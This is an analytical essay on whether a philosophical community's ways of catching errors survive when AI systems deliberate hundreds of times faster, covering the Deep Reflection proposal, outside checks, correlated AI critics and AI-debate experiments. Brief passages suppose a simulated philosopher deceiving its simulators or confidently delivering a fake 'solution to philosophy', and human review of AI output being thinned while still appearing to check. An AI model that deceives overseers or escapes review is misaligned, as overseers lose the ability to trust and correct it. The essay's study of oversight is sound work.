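# Which error-correction mechanisms of a philosophical community survive at machine speed

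## Philosophy as community work, and proposals to run it as software

Academic philosophy is the work of a community. One philosopher publishes an argument, others attack it, the author repairs it or gives it up, and a generation later students who took no side in the debate read all of it. Processes like these can work as error-correction mechanisms, which make a community more likely to drop a false or badly supported view than a true or well supported one. They developed among people who read, argue and grow old at a human pace. Some writers now expect AI systems to do much of the world's philosophical thinking, hundreds of times faster than people do. It is far from clear that the mechanisms would still work at that speed, and philosophers rely on them more than most inquirers do.

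### No answer key

Experimental scientists have no answer key like the one in the back of an algebra textbook, but trying to reproduce a result does part of the same job. In the case of cold fusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* mentions, other researchers tried to reproduce the effect and failed.

Philosophers mostly have to do without either. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes, is an example. It appears in *For A Deep Reflection*, an online essay on how humanity should plan its distant future. Totalism holds that the value of a population is the sum of its members' welfare. Critical-level views instead add up how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold, so a person below it subtracts value. If the threshold is 1 and ten billion people each have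 a welfare of 0.5, the population's value is plus five billion under totalism and minus five billion under the critical-level view. The description already includes every relevant fact about these people, and the two views still disagree. Logic can show that certain premises are inconsistent with denying a conclusion, but it can't show whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. Even a philosopher who doubts that the subject is a priori (a matter of thought without observation) would struggle to name an observation that would settle this disagreement.

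The difference from science is one of degree. The philosopher of science Helen Longino starts from the fact that data never single out one theory, so scientists need background assumptions to connect the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her argument, anyone who follows the chain of justification far enough reaches assumptions for which no evidence is available. At that point, the only check on personal preference is criticism from other people. Moral philosophers work with such assumptions from the start, while a physicist may go a whole career without reaching them.

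Someone who receives a philosophical conclusion can't check whether it is right, so she can only ask what scrutiny it had to survive. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in 1859, arguing that because people are fallible, only open critical discussion can assure them that their beliefs are justified. Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1868 that "we individually cannot hope to attain the ultimate philosophy."

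Larry Laudan and Susan Haack, among others, hold that sound reasoning by individuals, rather than the community, makes inquiry reliable, and that public knowledge is roughly the sum of many individuals' good judgments. Miriam Solomon defends nearly the opposite view, that a community can be rational while its members are not, because a researcher who clings to a losing theory keeps in circulation the data that any winning theory must eventually explain. But Solomon measures rationality by empirical success, which moral philosophers and metaphysicians can seldom point to. Software for doing philosophy may need only a good enough reasoner if Laudan and Haack are right, but it has to contain a community if Solomon or Longino is right.

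### Longino's four conditions

People can talk to each other for centuries and merely spread one faction's prejudices. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), Longino names four features that a community needs if its members' criticism is to correct anything. She is writing about science, but none of the four depends on laboratories.

The first condition is that there must be publicly recognized venues, such as Lee and Schunn's examples of journals and conferences, where people criticize evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. The second is uptake. Longino requires a community's beliefs to change over time in response to what dissenters say, so tolerating them isn't enough. A journal that printed every objection it received would still fail this condition if its readers never changed their views.

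Shared standards come third. They oblige members to answer criticism that bears on the community's aims, but they also limit which criticism members must answer, so a philosopher of mind need not reply to every letter from a stranger. A critic can challenge the standards themselves, but only while holding some other standards fixed.

The last condition is equality of intellectual authority, which Longino later called "tempered" equality. A consensus counts for little if it comes from money, political power or the exclusion of some people. All relevant perspectives must be included in the discussion, though this doesn't give everyone equal authority on every matter regardless of training or record. The purpose is partly to expose assumptions that go unnoticed because everyone present shares them, which requires members who don't share them. Rolin (2021) quotes Longino as saying that a diversity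 of perspectives is necessary for effective criticism.

Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that Longino's objectivity amounts to agreement among people about standards that belong to their own context, and that the resulting case for diversity is political, although Longino meant it to be epistemic. The objection is stronger for philosophy than for physics. If physicists satisfied all four conditions and still agreed on a falsehood, their instruments might reveal the error. Philosophers, without such instruments, could go on agreeing on a falsehood for a very long time. So it seems right to claim only that, where the conditions hold, criticism has a chance of removing errors that some member of the community is in a position to notice.

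Longino requires that beliefs change over time, but she doesn't say how much time, so a debate that took a century could in principle meet her four conditions just as well in an afternoon. This is part of what makes the next proposals tempting.

### From a Long Reflection to a Deep Reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity, once safe from extinction and comparable disasters, would take its time working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible on a cosmic scale. William MacAskill, also an Oxford philosopher, had argued for the same idea. The introduction to an interview with him in *Quotes about the long reflection* justifies it on the grounds that people today are probably making major moral errors, as their ancestors did, and that a morality close to common-sense intuitions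 will preserve those errors and carry them into space.

The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long the reflection would last: "centuries (or more)" from Ord, "perhaps tens of thousands of years" from Greaves and colleagues, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill. These figures make more sense as judgments of how long it would be worth spending, given the stakes, than as forecasts. Still, such a wide range suggests that nobody has a good idea of how fast moral philosophy advances, or what would show that it had finished.

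The proposal has drawn much criticism. *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) includes a piece by the economist Robin Hanson, who calls it a "crazy bad idea" in the title, and another that likens it to a great stagnation. The list also quotes Owen Cotton-Barratt's worry that some ingredient might distort an otherwise good reflective process from the inside. The EA Forum Wiki entry includes the objection that safety and reflection may not be separate stages, because reducing existential risk trades off against keeping moral options open throughout.

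Much of the resistance concerns delay, which AI seems to offer a way to avoid. *For A Deep Reflection* grants that people will not freeze progress for a thousand years while they reflect. But it argues that once AI can automate cognitive labor, a great deal of that labor can happen very quickly, a premise for which it relies on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought. As computation gets cheaper and AI systems improve, an AI-assisted "Deep Reflection" might "at some point" produce much more progress in a few years than humans could in 1,000.

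The speed-up factor, k, is the number of years of human-pace deliberation that a system performs in one calendar year. A thousand years' worth in five years gives k = 200. The essay's claim is about progress, but k measures deliberation, and more deliberation doesn't necessarily mean more progress if the community isn't catching its mistakes. With poor error correction, a community with k = 200 might reach a wrong answer 200 times sooner and be confident in it.

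The essay argues that more reflection should help anyway. It would be a strange coincidence if people now reflected exactly the right amount, so anyone who doubts that more reflection would improve big decisions ought to favor less. This is fairly persuasive about the amount of reflection, but the Deep Reflection also changes the kind of process that does the reflecting, which the argument doesn't address. A person can believe that human philosophers should think longer without having a view on whether a data center should do the thinking for them within days.

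One reader's comment under the essay raises the same problem. The reader writes that every step of reasoning may be wrong, so the more steps people take before checking themselves against the world, the more likely a catastrophic mistake becomes. Suppose each step is sound with probability 0.999 and the errors are independent. A chain of a thousand steps is then sound throughout about 37 percent of the time, and a chain of ten thousand almost never. This assumes that nobody catches an error along the way, and critics inside the process might. The essay would add that superintelligent systems will reason better at each step, and perhaps they will. But without known answers to check against, it is hard to see how anyone would measure the improvement on the questions that matter here, so people would have to rely on whatever error-correction mechanisms the process contains.

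Clay and Ontiveros make a less ambitious proposal in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*. They want tools for human philosophers, such as programs that find literature, put arguments into formal notation, trace the consequences of a position, or answer as Philippa Foot or a Platonist might. They expect an effect comparable to that of writing. They also insist that progress belongs to the field, so improving one isolated philosopher is not enough, and they expressly set aside AI systems that do philosophy themselves. Their plan keeps the human community and its ways of finding mistakes, but the community also remains the bottleneck, because people still have to read objections and change their minds. A speedup by a factor of 200 requires machines to do the deliberating.

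### Stealing the philosopher

The most direct discussion of what would have to move into software took place in the comments under *Are we so good to simulate?*, a LessWrong post about whether people live in a computer simulation. One commenter had ridiculed the idea of simulating a whole history to get intellectual labor out of it. Wei Dai, who has written for years on metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress), wasn't so sure. He suggested that a civilization with vast computing power but no talent for philosophy might simulate another civilization that seems good at it, and take the results.

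The other commenter answered that simulators who can steal the philosophy of a simulated world can also pull out a philosopher and question them directly. The commenter added that simulators who haven't solved philosophy have all the more reason to use "fewer moving parts" that they don't understand.

Dai replied that the ability to make philosophical progress may be a property of civilizations, and that individuals or even small groups may lack it. Philosophers draw motivation from the people around them and work with them. When asked for an example of progress made by a civilization, Dai said that all philosophical progress was an example, because whoever made each advance probably couldn't or wouldn't have made it in isolation. Dai allowed for an intermediate option, in which simulators who understood humans well enough might create many people and give them institutions that let them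 collaborate without going crazy or running out of different ideas. But it might still be easier to simulate the whole civilization and rely on its existing institutions.

The two also disagreed about danger. The other commenter said that if one human could turn on you, you certainly shouldn't be watching a planet full of them, especially one about to build AI that might give its simulators a fake "solution to philosophy". Dai would stop the simulation before that point. Dai also argued that people in an obviously artificial setting have a reason to deceive because they know they are working for somebody else, whereas people in what looks like their native world want the answers for themselves.

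Sincere error would be even worse than deception. Dai pointed out that a boxed philosopher could sincerely and confidently announce that philosophy was solved and hand over nonsense. It is unclear how the simulators would know that they had recreated the right institutions. Dai admitted that they face a version of this problem when they choose which civilization to run. The box adds a second place where they could go wrong. The other commenter drew the opposite lesson, that simulators with criteria for choosing a good civilization should skip the simulation and build a philosopher from those criteria.

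That last move is clever, but it requires more knowledge than choosing does. Patients pick good doctors without being able to train one, but they can also see whether they get better. The simulators have no comparable evidence, so the comparison gives Dai only limited support. The advice about moving parts has the same problem. An engineer who removes a valve she doesn't understand can run the pump and see what happens. If simulators reduce a philosophical community to one mind, the output may look just as assured as before, so they might not notice that anything was lost.

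Dai's case is also incomplete, because philosophers could need other people for motivation and ideas without needing a whole civilization to catch their errors. Some parts of a human philosopher's surroundings may not matter to the work, and a simulator could leave them out. Neither commenter tried to say which parts these are.

A team that builds a Deep Reflection will have to say which of a philosophical community's ways of correcting errors remain when the community runs 200 times faster and the world around it doesn't speed up. The team can easily supply a forum and written standards, and it can instruct its systems to take each other's objections seriously. But human philosophers have also found their mistakes by other means. They have repeated each other's work and let their tempers cool, and younger people took their posts when they died. The public protested against some of their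 conclusions, and people had to live with the results of others.

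## Three things a correction can depend on: computation, elapsed time and the outside world

Suppose a philosopher shows a colleague a paper on animal ethics, and the colleague finds a step that doesn't follow. A colleague who read a thousand times faster would have found it almost at once. Now suppose the colleague misses it, and the paper persuades a city to change its slaughterhouse rules. The mistake comes out a year later, when the workers explain that the new rules frighten the animals more than the old ones did. Faster reading wouldn't have sped up that discovery much, because the workers had to try the rules first.

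An error-correction mechanism is compute-bound if adding computation alone produces more correction. The colleague's check becomes compute-bound once software does the reading. A mechanism is world-bound if it needs information or resistance from outside the deliberating system, as the workers' complaint does. A mechanism is clock-bound if it needs calendar time to pass, however much computation is available. For example, an author who is too angry to read a critic fairly may need a week to calm down, and thinking harder won't shorten the wait.

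### The sorting test

These dependencies are hard to distinguish in human communities, because a thirty-year debate involves thought, elapsed time and outside events all at once. One test is whether each unit of deliberation still receives as much correction when everything inside the system runs k times faster and everything outside stays the same. With a compute-bound mechanism it does, because the critics speed up along with the authors. With a clock-bound or world-bound mechanism it receives less. Cutting the system off from all outside news would distinguish those two, since a clock-bound mechanism, such as an author's anger fading, would still work, while a world-bound one, such as news from a slaughterhouse, would stop.

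The rate at which a philosophical community receives outside objections depends on whether it is measured per calendar year or per year of deliberation. Suppose outsiders send the community forty good objections each calendar year. At human pace, that is forty per year of deliberation. At k = 1,000, the community completes a thousand years of deliberation in each calendar year, so it receives one objection every 25 years of deliberation. A 30-year generation then spans only 11 days of outside events. Even at k = 200, it spans only eight weeks.

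One could reply that outside objections should be counted per decision, not per year of the community's thought. If people act on the community's conclusions no faster than they used to, each conclusion they act on may face as many outside objections as before, which is one reason to let adoption stay slow. But those conclusions would rest on a far longer chain of reasoning, and an outsider who sees that something has gone wrong can't easily tell which step failed.

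### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe a thought experiment about a similar mismatch. They imagine the scientific, technological and political developments of 1925 to 2025 all happening in the decade after 1925. At first they speed up the social changes tenfold as well. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote afterwards that he and the others involved would have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

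As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, though, if everything sped up by the same factor, history would take the same course. Kennedy's 20 minutes would be as good as the time he really had if he also thought ten times faster. So they offer another version, in which technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025 but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They would then have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it, so they would be more likely to make a major blunder.

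A Deep Reflection would reverse the roles in the thought experiment, where technology outpaces the people who deliberate about it. The deliberators would instead outpace everything in the outside world that they might learn from.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development, because researchers can advance the first two by a priori reasoning or simulation, while drug trials on people are slow. Philosophers also work mostly by thinking, so AI could speed up their production of arguments as much as it speeds up mathematics. Mathematicians can usually check proofs by thinking as well, but some checks on philosophers may depend on the outside world. If so, corrections could fall far behind the arguments, because they would arrive as slowly as drug trial results.

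One reply to the general worry about bottlenecks is that overall progress is an average across fields, so slow fields don't hold back fast ones. That's true of the average, but a particular argument that needs a slow check still has to wait for it. A better reply is that when thinking takes little time, researchers can plan each experiment very carefully and get far more out of the data. A fast philosophical community could similarly spend a century of thought on one letter from a slaughterhouse worker, and it would surely learn more from the letter than a busy human reader would. It still couldn't learn what the worker left out, and eventually more rereading would yield very little.

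### Faster thinkers or more of them

A thousandfold speed-up could mean one community whose members think a thousand times faster, or a thousand copies of a community that thinks at human speed.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, use Sudoku to explain why parallel computation can't always replace serial computation. In an easy, or "wide", puzzle, many blanks don't depend on each other, so several solvers can finish sooner than one. In a hard, or "deep", puzzle, each blank depends on others, so extra solvers mostly have to wait. They hypothesize that more parallel computation isn't enough for many important problems, such as mathematical question answering. They acknowledge that their arguments concern the worst case, so a parallel method may still solve most of the instances that come up, or get close enough for practical purposes.

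Parts of a philosophical exchange have to happen in sequence. A thousand copies can look for objections to the same paper at the same time, but the author can't reply until somebody objects, and the critics can't respond until the author has replied. Even when work can be done in parallel, speed grows more slowly than effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse conservatively estimate that a hundred times as much research effort makes progress only about thirty times as fast, chiefly because researchers duplicate each other's work. On the same curve, a thousand times the effort makes progress about 180 times as fast. The estimate concerns technological research, and they cite evidence that it is too pessimistic for AI, since part of the human effect may come from less able people entering the profession. But copies of one system seem more likely than human researchers to have the same idea.

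Copies that think at human pace have one advantage over faster thinkers. Clock-bound mechanisms still work for each copy, because a copy that needs a week gets one. World-bound mechanisms don't benefit in the same way, because all thousand copies read the same report about one slaughterhouse, which gives them only one report's worth of evidence.

### What the month was for

The result of the sorting test can depend on whether we apply it to a mechanism's function or to the way humans carry it out. Many writers put a draft away for a month and then reread it. The function of the wait is to provide a fresh reader, who no longer remembers what the author meant and sees only what is on the page. Software can get a fresh reader immediately by giving the draft to a copy that has never seen it, so the function passes the test even though the month-long wait fails.

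Few correction mechanisms seem to depend on elapsed time itself. A language model and its notes don't change while they sit on a disk for a month. When a mechanism seems to need calendar time, the reason may be that human brains need it, in which case software might make the same correction another way. Or something may arrive from outside during the wait, in which case the mechanism depends on the outside world.

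A designer may reproduce one function of a delay and overlook others. A writer who puts a paper away for a month can return to it as a fresh reader, but may also have had dinner during that month with somebody who hates its thesis. Replacing the month with a new copy of the software provides a fresh reader but leaves out any objections the writer would have heard at dinner. Nobody has a complete list of what a month does for a writer, so anyone who claims that software reproduces "the mechanism" has to say which function it reproduces, and then look for others.

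### Waiting or skipping

Suppose a debate takes thirty years, and 5 percent of that time, eighteen months, is spent waiting for results from the outside world, perhaps from a trial of the new slaughterhouse rules. At k = 1,000, the remaining twenty-eight and a half years of reasoning take about ten days. The debate still takes about eighteen months and ten days, which is slightly less than 20 times faster than before, and even infinitely fast reasoning would save only those ten days.

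This is an instance of Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. If a fraction w of a process must wait and the rest runs k times faster, the speed-up of the whole is

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k),

which can never exceed 1/w. With w = 0.05 the limit is 20. Going from k = 200 to k = 1,000 raises the overall speed-up only from about 18 to just under 20.

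*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to people who work with AI agents. In its deliberately simple model, human judgment can't speed up on matters where the agent can't predict what people want, and physical waits such as clinical trials add to the delay. Liang also mentions John Gustafson's counterpoint to Amdahl, that extra computing power can go into doing more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. The system can turn to a thousand other debates while one waits for its trial, but if each of those needs its own trial, somebody has to run a thousand trials.

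A system could also work out in advance what it would conclude if the trial succeeded and if it failed. Ten outstanding yes-or-no results have 1,024 possible combinations, which very fast reasoners could consider. But they couldn't prepare this way for a complaint nobody had imagined, and such complaints are a large part of why outsiders are worth hearing.

All of this assumes that the system waits for the trial. If it skips the trial and carries on, it keeps its full thousandfold speed-up but loses the check. Computer engineers are seldom tempted to skip the wait, because a program can't compute without its data. But a philosophical argument reads the same whether or not anyone has tested its conclusion.

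Software companies already face this choice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as its Claude models write it. The paper itself warns that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human overseers long before any of it is too difficult for experts to understand. Even if nobody abolishes review, reviewers may read a little less of each submission every month, so that the process speeds up while still appearing to include a check.

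### Ten thousand steps between checks

Errors between outside checks can become much more likely when reasoning speeds up and the checks don't. In the earlier example, each step in a chain of reasoning is sound with probability 0.999. If an outside check after every 10 steps finds any error made since the last one, the chance of reaching the next check without an error is 0.999^10, or 99 percent. If the reasoning speeds up a thousandfold and the checks don't, there are 10,000 steps between checks, and the chance falls to 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

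Internal criticism helps a great deal. If critics inside the system catch and repair 90 percent of the errors as they occur, the rate of surviving errors falls from 1 in 1,000 steps to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of reaching the next check without one rises to about 37 percent. To get back to 99 percent, the critics would have to catch 99.9 percent of the errors. Three critics who each catch 90 percent would achieve this if their misses were unrelated, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. More generally, to make up for a k-fold speed-up, the critics together can let through only about one error in k.

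Liang does a similar calculation in reverse, starting with a target reliability and working out how many steps can safely pass between checks. On that model, the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the work. So a community that thinks 1,000 times faster, but whose steps and critics are no better, needs 1,000 times as many outside checks a year.

The example is crude because it treats every error as fatal, whereas a philosophical conclusion may have several separate arguments behind it and survive the loss of one. It also treats the outside check as perfect, though a trial of slaughterhouse rules might reveal nothing about an error in the theory of welfare behind them. Finally, it gives every step the same chance of failing, independent of the other steps.

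Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, provides some evidence about that last assumption. He finds that a constant chance of failure fits the performance of early 2025 AI agents on software and research tasks fairly well. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Human success rates fell more slowly, perhaps because people are better at repairing their earlier mistakes, though Ord notes that pooling people of different abilities could produce the same curve.

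Other results suggest that the assumption overestimates how well the machines do on long tasks. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, all well behind today's best, on sequences of dependent operations. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, and a model that had made an error rarely recovered. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model's results on short tasks implied a 33 percent success rate on long ones, but it achieved only 22 percent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running AI agents, calls independent error at each step "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Some agents perform well for a very long time and then go badly wrong.

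The survey also gives a reason to doubt that internal critics would catch 90 percent of errors. Models that check their own reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably improve their answers and can make them worse. In one comparison, a model that was right 94 percent of the time corrected 16.7 percent of its own errors, while the much weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8 percent. The suggested explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. A separate critic might well do better than a model checking itself.

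The best evidence on the other side is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which describes an unusually pure case of compute-bound correction. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. For each move, the system sampled answers from a language model until one answer was several votes ahead of every other. It made over a million dependent moves without an error. If a sample is right with probability 0.999 and only one wrong answer competes with it, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion.

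But the method relies on conditions that philosophers can't count on. The task must already be divided into steps, and at each step the right answer must be at least as likely as any wrong one. If the right answer has only a 40 percent chance against a single rival, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right one 23 percent of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2 percent of the time. So if most of the reasoners share a false moral assumption, further voting only makes the system more likely to settle on it.

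### Critics who miss the same errors

The calculation with three critics also depends on independence, the degree to which two critics or two runs don't share errors. Suppose that every critic of a certain kind misses the same 5 percent of errors, perhaps because they all learned from the same books. Then these critics can't catch more than 95 percent of errors, however many of them there are, and the chance of getting through 10,000 steps without an error never rises above 61 percent. More computation provides more critics of the same kind. More time may not help either, because a department that hires only its own students can pass on a mistake for a century.

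In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how far AI judges share their errors. The judges picked the better of two responses in cases where the data included a reference answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. But all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By a standard formula for correlated votes, they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors.

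Computation can still help if it is used to run critics that differ. *The Horizon Gap* describes an experiment in which three different AI monitors did 2.4 times better than three copies of one monitor with the same computing budget. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on astrophysics papers with deliberately inserted errors, found that reviewers with similar detection rates caught visibly different errors. So software critics don't always miss the same errors. Whether they do seems to depend a good deal on the task and on how their designers built them.

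In these tests, however, the researchers could tell when two critics had missed the same error because they either had reference answers or had planted the errors themselves. Philosophers have no answer key, so they can observe only how often their critics agree, and critics agree both when they are all right and when they have all made the same mistake.

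## Criticism by opponents

The most familiar way to find a mistake in a philosophical argument is to let people who reject its conclusion attack it. For example, totalism ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, and the best-known objection to it dates from 1984, when the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed what it implies about very large populations. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion. Ten trillion people with a welfare of 0.2 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of two trillion, so totalism ranks the larger population higher. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Some totalists reply that people's intuitions about trillions of lives are poor evidence, and others accept the conclusion.

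For this kind of criticism to correct an error, someone has to find an objection, someone has to press it when defenders reply, and someone has to judge whether it survives the reply. If it does, the people who held the view have to change their minds. Parfit's objection takes a paragraph to state, and philosophers are still judging it four decades later.

AI systems could most easily speed up the search for objections, which is limited mainly by computing power. A designer can have a thousand AI critics review a draft overnight, and more critics should find more mistakes, except those they all miss. It is less clear that more computation also improves judgment or makes anyone more willing to change their mind. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which AI systems debate each other.

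### How AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check directly. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, up to a set limit. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

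In a debate between AI systems, the judge never has to check the whole answer. Suppose one system defends a 300-page argument and the other says there is a mistake in chapter four. If the defender stands by chapter four, the attacker names a page, then a sentence, and the judge reads that sentence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as zooming in on a claim that is easy to verify.

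Irving and colleagues explain the potential gain with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Without debate, a judge with limited time can handle problems in the class NP, where somebody can supply a proof short enough to check. If both sides debate perfectly, the same judge could answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 percent to 88.9 percent when two debaters competed to convince it.

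In the original debate scheme, the honest debater might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many.

These protocols still need a judge who can settle the last small claim. A competent judge can probably do so if the debaters disagree about whether an inference is valid. But a debate about totalism may narrow to the claim that the larger population is better. The judge then knows what the debaters disagree about but cannot check who is right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a contribution to the theory, accepts that many tasks are subjective or fuzzy enough to require human judgment.

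### Debates in front of a judge

Human judges seem to learn something from AI debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and then picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement and the judge could question it, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Having an opposing debater seems to have helped, although the debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy wasn't much better than chance.

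With AI judges, the results depended on the model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 percent to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 percent to 78.9 percent, though the fall may be due to chance. A further test is more relevant to philosophy, because anyone who judges a philosophical debate brings background views to it, and no experimenter can tell them which of those views are false. The researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from either the true or the false general view of each topic. Debate raised the accuracy of the well-informed judges from 91.4 percent to 93.4 percent and lowered that of the misinformed ones from 13.1 percent to 8.1 percent. Both groups had read the same debates, and on average both moved a little further in the direction they already leaned. Misinformed judges running on Gemini 2.5 Pro instead improved, from 3.5 percent to 20.2 percent, but were still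 usually wrong.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only from the solver. For the other two, it made no difference.

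In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less when they had a critic. One of these judges verified the solution itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. It treated the critic's disagreement as testimony and summarized it. More critics of this kind would give the judge more testimony but might not make it check more.

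Pressing the objection rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairs, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. This doesn't show that philosophers could stop after one exchange. A bug in a program remains a bug whatever the programmer says, but a philosopher's reply may show that the critic misread a premise, or may repair the argument in a way that invites a new objection. Elasky and colleagues say they haven't shown that their results carry over to fuzzier subjects.

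### Debate without a judge

Many AI systems debate without a separate judge. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much the revising contributes.

In the mathematical model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. The probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the agent's total count, and its "belief" in the right answer is the right answer's share. After each round, the agent adds one count for every answer it saw, including its own.

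Suppose there are three agents and two possible answers, and each agent starts with three counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one. Each then has a belief of 3/5, or 0.6, in the right answer. One round of debate can go four ways:

| Agents who answer correctly | Chance | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 0.5 |
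| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 0.375 |

The average of the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6, the same as the agents' starting belief. Mathematicians call a process a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value. A hundred more rounds would also leave the expected belief at 0.6, although a particular group might drift far towards either answer. The proof assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears from, as it does when identical copies all hear each other.

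When the three agents vote before debating, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time, because two correct agents can outvote a mistaken one. One round of debate before the vote lowers this slightly, to 64.2 percent, because it gives all three agents the same new belief and makes their errors more likely to coincide.

Choi and colleagues tested this on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model each time. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 percent and a simple vote 76.9 percent. The best form of debate reached 73.8 percent after two rounds and fell to 70.5 percent after five. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single agent averaged 62.0 percent, a vote 72.4 percent, and the best form of debate 69.9 percent. A larger Qwen model showed a similar pattern on two of the benchmarks. Debate sometimes did worse than a martingale, which would leave the agents' expected accuracy unchanged.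 On arithmetic problems, a single Qwen agent was right 81 percent of the time and a vote 99 percent. After the agents had read one another's answers and revised their own for five rounds, the vote was right only 67 percent of the time, apparently because they had persuaded each other to abandon correct answers.

The model's agents count answers and ignore reasons, which may limit how much it tells us about philosophy. A philosopher who sees that two of her premises contradict each other gives one up, even if she is the only person in the room who does. If good reasons persuade people more often than bad ones, expected belief will drift towards the truth. The martingale therefore describes a debate in which reasons make no difference, and the experiments suggest that they made very little among small models answering benchmark questions.

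Later work identifies conditions under which debate does better. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) restates the result for similar agents who all hear one another, and observes that debate can still change how much their answers vary or correlate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that expected belief rises if agents state their confidence, confident answers are more often right, and agents give those answers more weight. If each right answer in the example counted twice as much as a wrong one, a round of debate would raise the expected belief from 0.6 to about 0.66.

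Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to debate in this way and started the debates from a more varied set of answers. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the Qwen model scored 36.1 percent, a modest gain over the 33.5 percent for a vote and 33.9 percent for ordinary debate. Carro and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety among AI judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3 percent to 64.3 percent, but did not help panels made up of one model, whose members tended to switch to the majority's answer whether it was right or wrong.

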